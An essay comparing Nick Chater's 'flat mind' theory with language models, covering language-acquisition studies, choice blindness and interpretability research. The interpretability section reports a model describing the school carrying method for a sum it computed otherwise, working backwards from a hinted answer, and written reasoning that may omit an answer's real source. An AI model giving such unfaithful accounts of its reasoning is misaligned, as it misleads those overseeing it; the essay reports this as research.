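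Training followed the order of the child's life, one day at a time. Each day ended with a replay of some earlier speech, to imitate what sleep may do for memory. After about a simulated year, the units matched the sounds of English fairly well. The models went on to learn thousands of words, at close to the pace each child's parents reported. *Science* published the study in the autumn of 2026. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) explains in the Russian report *Neural Network Trained on Audio of a Thousand Days of Infants' Language* that models trained on only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, and that models without the replay did poorly even with a lot of recordings.

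This is impressive evidence that a learner can find words in a stream of speech without built-in knowledge of phonemes. It is weaker evidence about real households, because Raviv and colleagues replaced the noisy recordings with a clean synthetic voice reading the transcripts. They also used three adjustable settings to capture the differences between children, which makes the close match less surprising. The "words" the models learned were only predictable strings of sounds, without meanings, and the study didn't test grammar, so it doesn't settle the argument over Chomsky.

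### Distinctions that models miss

Roni Katzir, who had earlier criticised the now-or-never bottleneck with Ansgar Endress, attacked the argument from language models in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023). He argues that models work with probabilities, while speakers can tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one. Models also miss some distinctions that speakers make. An example from his work with Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla is "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon". The sentence is clumsy but grammatical, and "who" is both the person John met and the person he will annoy. English speakers reject the sentence if "you" is added after "annoy".

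Lan, Chemla and Katzir found that networks trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters did badly on such pairs. When they added examples of the construction to one network's training text, that network improved considerably. They tentatively concluded that ordinary language contains too few examples to learn from, so people must rely on something they don't get from the input. This is a much better argument for innate grammar than the general claim that learning from examples is impossible, because it identifies something specific that the input seems to lack. Its weakness is that the adults who judge these sentences have been hearing and reading language for decades. It would be stronger if young children could make the same distinction.

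Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) raise a related objection in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to judge sentences in which the verb agrees with the wrong noun, as in "the key to the drawers are on the table". People who know the rule consistently reject such sentences, but ChatGPT rejected some and accepted others, and gave explanations that no speaker would give. However, asking a chatbot to judge sentences also tests whether it can discuss grammar. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found in 2023 that models often do better when researchers directly compare the probabilities the models assign to the sentences.

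Chomsky objects that models would learn impossible languages as readily as human ones, and so can't explain why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions that no community could plausibly speak, such as English with its words shuffled. The models learned real English more easily. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, although some of the altered languages were much closer to English than others.

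Creoles, one of Chater's own examples, are harder for a theory based on prediction to explain. Adults who share no language often develop a pidgin, which has a basic vocabulary and very little grammar. Their children turn it into a creole, with regular word order and sometimes word endings that the parents never used. The ideal learner of 2007 produces language indistinguishable from what it has heard, so if it heard only pidgin, it would presumably produce pidgin. Chater sees the creole as a sign of a natural ability to organise language, which he doesn't think is specific to language. A believer in universal grammar would attribute the new grammar to innate grammar. Studying a model trained on text can't settle which explanation is right, because the text already contains grammar that people created.

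### What children do besides listening

Everything so far concerns grammar, and a learner can be good at grammar without understanding much. ChatGPT got things wrong in grammatically flawless sentences, and a two-year-old with hardly any grammar can understand much of what is going on. So even if models have shown that grammar needn't be innate, Chater can still maintain that they don't understand what they write.

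Some researchers think the important difference is what children do while they learn. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland describes children crawling towards new toys, putting things in their mouths and pointing at whatever interests them. Each of these actions changes what the child sees and what adults say next. A language model's predictions during training don't affect which text it gets next.

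Sight alone can help a model with grounding. Scientific American described a model from 2024 that learned to match words with images from 61 hours of video and speech, recorded by a camera on one child's head. It needed no built-in assumptions about what words can mean. But the child chose where to look, so his curiosity shaped the data the model learned from.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik makes curiosity and exploration central to her comparison of children and language models. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) presents the case through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers offer to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. In a version Gopnik had told earlier, the stone is the algorithm, and the public supplies the text, ratings and carefully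 worded prompts. On this view, a language model passes on what people have already found out, whereas children also find things out for themselves.

Gopnik tested part of this with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in 2023. They asked children aged three to seven how to draw a circle without a compass, offering a ruler, a teapot with a round base and an irrelevant object. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot works. Across similar problems, the children chose the useful object about 85% of the time, GPT-4 about 76%, and an older OpenAI model less than 10%. The two models differed far more from each other than GPT-4 did from the children, so this test is unlikely to separate children from the models of late 2026. The test also supplied the problem and the objects, while a child at home often has to come up with both.

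## What language models show about human thought

On The Jim Rutt Show in early 2023, Rutt asked Chater whether language models had any bearing on *The Mind Is Flat*, the book in which Chater argues that people improvise their thoughts. Chater replied that models show "how far you can get with a really shallow approach". He said people are "not that shallow", because they reason and understand some aspects of the world, but are still pretty shallow, and that ChatGPT is "much, much flatter than we are".

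Chater used "shallow" to mean lacking a deep model of the world, and he gave himself as an example. He said he doesn't really know what separates a cup from a mug, or what gravity is, though he manages to "blunder around" his daily life. He added that his explanations of such things soon collapse if anyone presses him.

These examples are awkward for the comparison. Even in early 2023, ChatGPT could write a competent paragraph about gravity or cups and mugs. If depth means being able to explain something when asked, ChatGPT's understanding of these things was already deeper than Chater's. He must have some other kind of depth in mind, perhaps the kind people show when they fetch the right mug from a cupboard and notice that it is cracked, which they can do without a definition. In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like vessels and found that they switched from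 "cup" to "bowl" as the vessels got wider. They switched sooner if he asked them to imagine mashed potato inside.

Chater returned to the subject in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Nick Chater* (2024), an interview with Tim Scarfe released on 1 March. Its list of contents includes a part called "Our brain is like the Shoggoth". A Shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and people in AI like to draw language models as a Shoggoth wearing a smiley-face mask. According to Video Highlight's *IS THE MIND REALLY FLAT?*, an automatic summary of the interview, the point was that people explain themselves by guessing about a brain whose workings they can't see. Language models likewise answer questions without looking back at how they reached the answer. The summary often leaves it unclear whether Chater or Scarfe is speaking, so its wording is a poor guide to Chater's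 own.

The interview also covered a puzzle about a wire-frame cube, probably from a 1979 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks. Hinton asked people to imagine a cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above, and to point to the other corners. Most people can easily imagine a cube, but they usually point to four corners in a level ring, when there are actually six in a zigzag. Their mental image apparently doesn't have the structure of a cube, although it feels as if it does.

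In the last part, one speaker, apparently Chater, doubted that AI would soon outrun humanity and compared the immediate effect of language models to that of a better Google search. He admitted he hadn't expected them to become so capable. According to the summary, someone also suggested that models talking only to each other would produce nothing new. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is evidence against the broader idea that models can only reflect what people already know, though people chose that problem.

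Chater doesn't seem to have repeated or withdrawn the "flatter" comparison since 2023. The nearest thing is a paper with ten co-authors, revised in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems are weak at metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. It treats the flat mind as one of two possibilities. People may observe their own thought processes and report what they find, or the mind may be flat, so that people see only the results of their thinking and construct a plausible story to explain them. If the mind is flat, an AI that explained itself would also have to construct a story.

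In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, an article about the published paper, Chater said that AI must learn "to reflect on how it reasons". This is a strange requirement if people can't do it either. But the paper suggests that even an inaccurate story about how they reason can be useful to people, because once they have put it into words, it constrains what they think and do next.

### Reasons for choices people never made

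The best-known evidence that people invent such stories is an experiment published in 2005 by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, which Chater discusses in *The Mind Is Flat*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of those rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden card to hand over the other photograph instead.

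People noticed the swap straight away only about 13% of the time. Including those who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. The others generally explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness. They found that these explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

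That last result helps Chater most. If people normally looked up a stored reason, we might expect their explanations of real choices to sound different from explanations that can't be true. But the two would still sound alike if people remembered the real reason on ordinary rounds and made up a similar-sounding one after a swap. The stakes were also very low, and people caught more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked. The experiment shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not that they always do.

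In a later study from 2014, the same group reported that people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. This fits Chater's view that one explanation shapes the next.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had already studied the kind of collapse Chater described in his gravity example. In the first of twelve studies, published in 2002, they asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, most of them devices. The students then had to write out, step by step, how a few of these worked, such as a zip or a cylinder lock. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, for procedures and for the plots of films.

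So people overrate one particular kind of knowledge. The students also corrected themselves after trying to explain, and even a sketchy idea of how a zip works is some knowledge of it. This supports Chater's description, "pretty shallow", better than it supports the claim that the mind has no depth at all.

### Inside a language model

Psychologists can show that an explanation is false only in special cases, such as after a conjuring trick. With a language model, researchers can examine the computation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate stand-in for the model from 30 million components called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which, then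 tested their conclusions by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of a model adding 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the 1.

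This closely resembles Chater's account of people. Anthropic suggests the cause is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without such help. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed something similar about people in 1977. They asked passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explained their choices by drawing on common beliefs about why anyone would choose a pair of stockings.

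Another of Anthropic's examples is even closer to choice blindness. The model had to calculate the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily do, and the question included a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, producing steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their explanations could in principle be records of what they did. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that they are. Written reasoning can omit the real source of an answer, or justify one that the model had in effect already reached.

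Rhyme is a harder case for Chater. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. They expected the model to improvise, writing word by word and finding a rhyme at the end. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The changes worked only at the line break, which is good evidence that the plan was there.

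The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a system trained to predict the next word can do more than choose whatever usually comes next. Chater describes ordinary speech as less planned than the model's poems, although human poets also pick their rhymes in advance.

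Knowing how a line will end isn't a deep model of the world and takes no knowledge of carrots, but the same study has a better example. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for capitals to get Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model also used some shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but it was still putting two facts together.

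This matters for Chater's original remark, because ChatGPT can show how far a shallow approach will go only if its own approach is shallow. He could reply that he meant the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was a different model. But he inferred that it was shallow from what it wrote, and the experiments on people give us reason to be cautious about judging a mind by what it says.

### What human understanding adds

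If people also improvise, without a deep model of the world to draw on, as Chater argues, it is hard to see what they have that ChatGPT lacks. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, complains that critics of AI often compare it with an idealised person who reasons from deep understanding, and cites Chater and Oaksford's work on probabilistic reasoning as evidence that real people don't. Tremblay concludes that human and artificial cognition are very much alike. That goes too far, since two systems can both work with probabilities and have little else in common. But Chater can't answer that people differ from ChatGPT by having a deep model of the world.

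Chater said on the podcast that "we are reasoners". This was a fair contrast with GPT-3, which got simple questions wrong, but it doesn't distinguish people well from systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even the small model in Anthropic's study could combine two facts about Texas. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* argues that models still can't handle tasks that need sensitivity to context, or new solutions for which no pattern exists. The proof makes the claim about new solutions hard to maintain. Sensitivity to context is a better candidate for what sets people apart, because it means picking out what matters now from everything one knows, which people do all day without noticing.

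Chater might instead say that people know when their reasoning has run out. Johnson and colleagues point out that models often make up an answer when they should admit ignorance. However, Lindsey and colleagues found a simple mechanism for avoiding this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for things it knows about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, switch the refusal off. The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, and the model then invents an answer. The Yale students made a similar but less serious mistake when they took their familiarity with zips for an understanding of how zips work.

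Chater also claimed on the podcast that people understand some aspects of the world. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that much of this knowledge is in language itself. Languages contain abstractions built up over many generations, so a powerful enough learner, human or artificial, can extract from them a compressed model of the world, including some of what causes what. If they are right, a model trained on text also has partial knowledge, and the question is how much it has and how reliable that knowledge is.

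One advantage people have, even without deep knowledge, is that they can check how things work. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion of explanatory depth was strongest for things with visible parts. Somebody looking at a bicycle can work out how the chain turns the wheel, and may then suppose they knew it all along. This suggests, though Chater didn't say so on the podcast, that people get by with sketchy knowledge because they can look at the world for the details. ChatGPT in early 2023 had only text. Current models can look at pictures, search the web and run programs, so the gap has narrowed.

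Shared context is the answer that best fits Chater's theory. Two people who are shallow in the same way can each guess what the other means by a leap such as calling a voice light. A machine that was shallow in a different way might guess wrong even if it knew far more. Johnson and colleagues give a related warning that an AI could overestimate the people it works with, or lack common ground such as shared emotions. Shared context explains how people understand each other, but not how they understand things like gravity, which is one of Chater's examples. A locksmith alone with a jammed lock understands something without guessing what anyone means. Models also learn from what people write, so they pick up many human associations.

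None of these answers identifies something that people have and models lack completely. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that language models already appear to have some understanding of language. Chater's own comparison also suggests this, because "flatter" is a matter of degree. But a few minutes earlier on the same podcast, he had said that ChatGPT worked without any understanding of the world.

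### Whether a machine can be evidence about people

Some researchers would reject the comparison because they think success in engineering reveals little about the human mind. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) contrasts chatbots with clocks. Anyone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, but the makers of chatbots developed them through a great deal of trial and error and often can't say why they work so well. A brain also uses less than a kilowatt-hour a day, while training a large model takes gigawatt-hours. Popescu-Belis is willing to believe that models understand language in their own way, but thinks they have taught us little about how people understand it.

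Linguists and cognitive scientists debated this in 2026 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published 25 commentaries on an article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald. The article defended language models as "model systems" for studying language, much like the mice that biologists study. Resnik (2026) tests that claim at three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the steps it takes and the hardware it runs on. A child and Claude can both add 36 and 59, for example, but they use different steps and hardware. Resnik thinks the claim is plainly false about hardware, poorly motivated about the steps and doubtful even about the problem. Resnik considers language models good tools for research but thinks calling them models of the mind is hype.

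Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) are harsher. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, they call the models useless for linguistics, partly because the models are probabilistic. Chater could hardly agree, since he has spent much of his career arguing that human reasoning is probabilistic too. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply that critics who object this way treat modern models like their much cruder predecessors, as if learning statistics from strings of words ruled out learning anything interesting. They also object to critics who assume that research will never improve on what exists in 2026.

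Chater can say that ChatGPT shows how far a shallow approach goes without claiming that people use the same approach. If a machine can talk fluently without a deep model of the world, then fluency alone can't show whether a person has one. Similarly, a pocket calculator does arithmetic without understanding numbers, but nobody concludes from this that mathematicians don't understand them. Evidence that human thought is shallow has to come from experiments on humans.

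The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada is more hopeful about what we can learn from language models. Sripada (2026) argues in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* that cognitive science used to have remarkably little to offer on how a physical system could use language freely, reason flexibly or be creative, and that language models are changing this. Researchers can at least take a working machine apart, though what they find may be nothing like the human version, as with the sum.

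Shah and colleagues think a single model that behaves like a person is, at most, proof that such behaviour is possible. To explain anything, researchers need to compare models that differ in known ways and find out which differences matter. They could apply this to Chater's claim by blocking a model's planning and intermediate steps, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and Texas, and measuring how much of its fluency remains. The result would show directly how much a shallow approach can achieve.
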